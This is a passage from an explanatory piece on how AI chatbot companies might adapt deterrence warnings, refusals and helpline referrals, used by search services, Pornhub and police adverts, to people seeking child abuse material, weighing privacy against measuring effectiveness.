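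Going by the research on searches, a warning shown at the moment of the request may well reduce further attempts in the same conversation and will lead a few people to seek help. A large drop in the total number of requests is unlikely. The warning should come with a refusal, as it did on all three search services. Because those services combined the two, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from the refusal.

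An AI chatbot could do better than Pornhub's chatbot, whose prewritten replies led to some disappointing conversations. An AI company could also follow the evaluators' recommendation to pass users directly to a trained person. But most chatbot users have an account, often with their real name and payment details. Someone who knows that the company reports child abuse offences to the authorities may be afraid to click on an offer of help, even if the helpline is anonymous. The company could avoid recording who uses the link, but it would then learn less about whether its message works.

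Accounts would also let a company check months later whether the people it warned had tried again, which neither the Tor engine nor Google could do. A small developer would have too few cases to learn anything alone and might need to pool its results with others.

The police adverts reached people before they had broken a rule on any service. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a notice to people who search for a chatbot without safeguards. An AI company can't show them the notice on its own site, because they are looking elsewhere. It would have to buy the advert from a search engine, as the police did.
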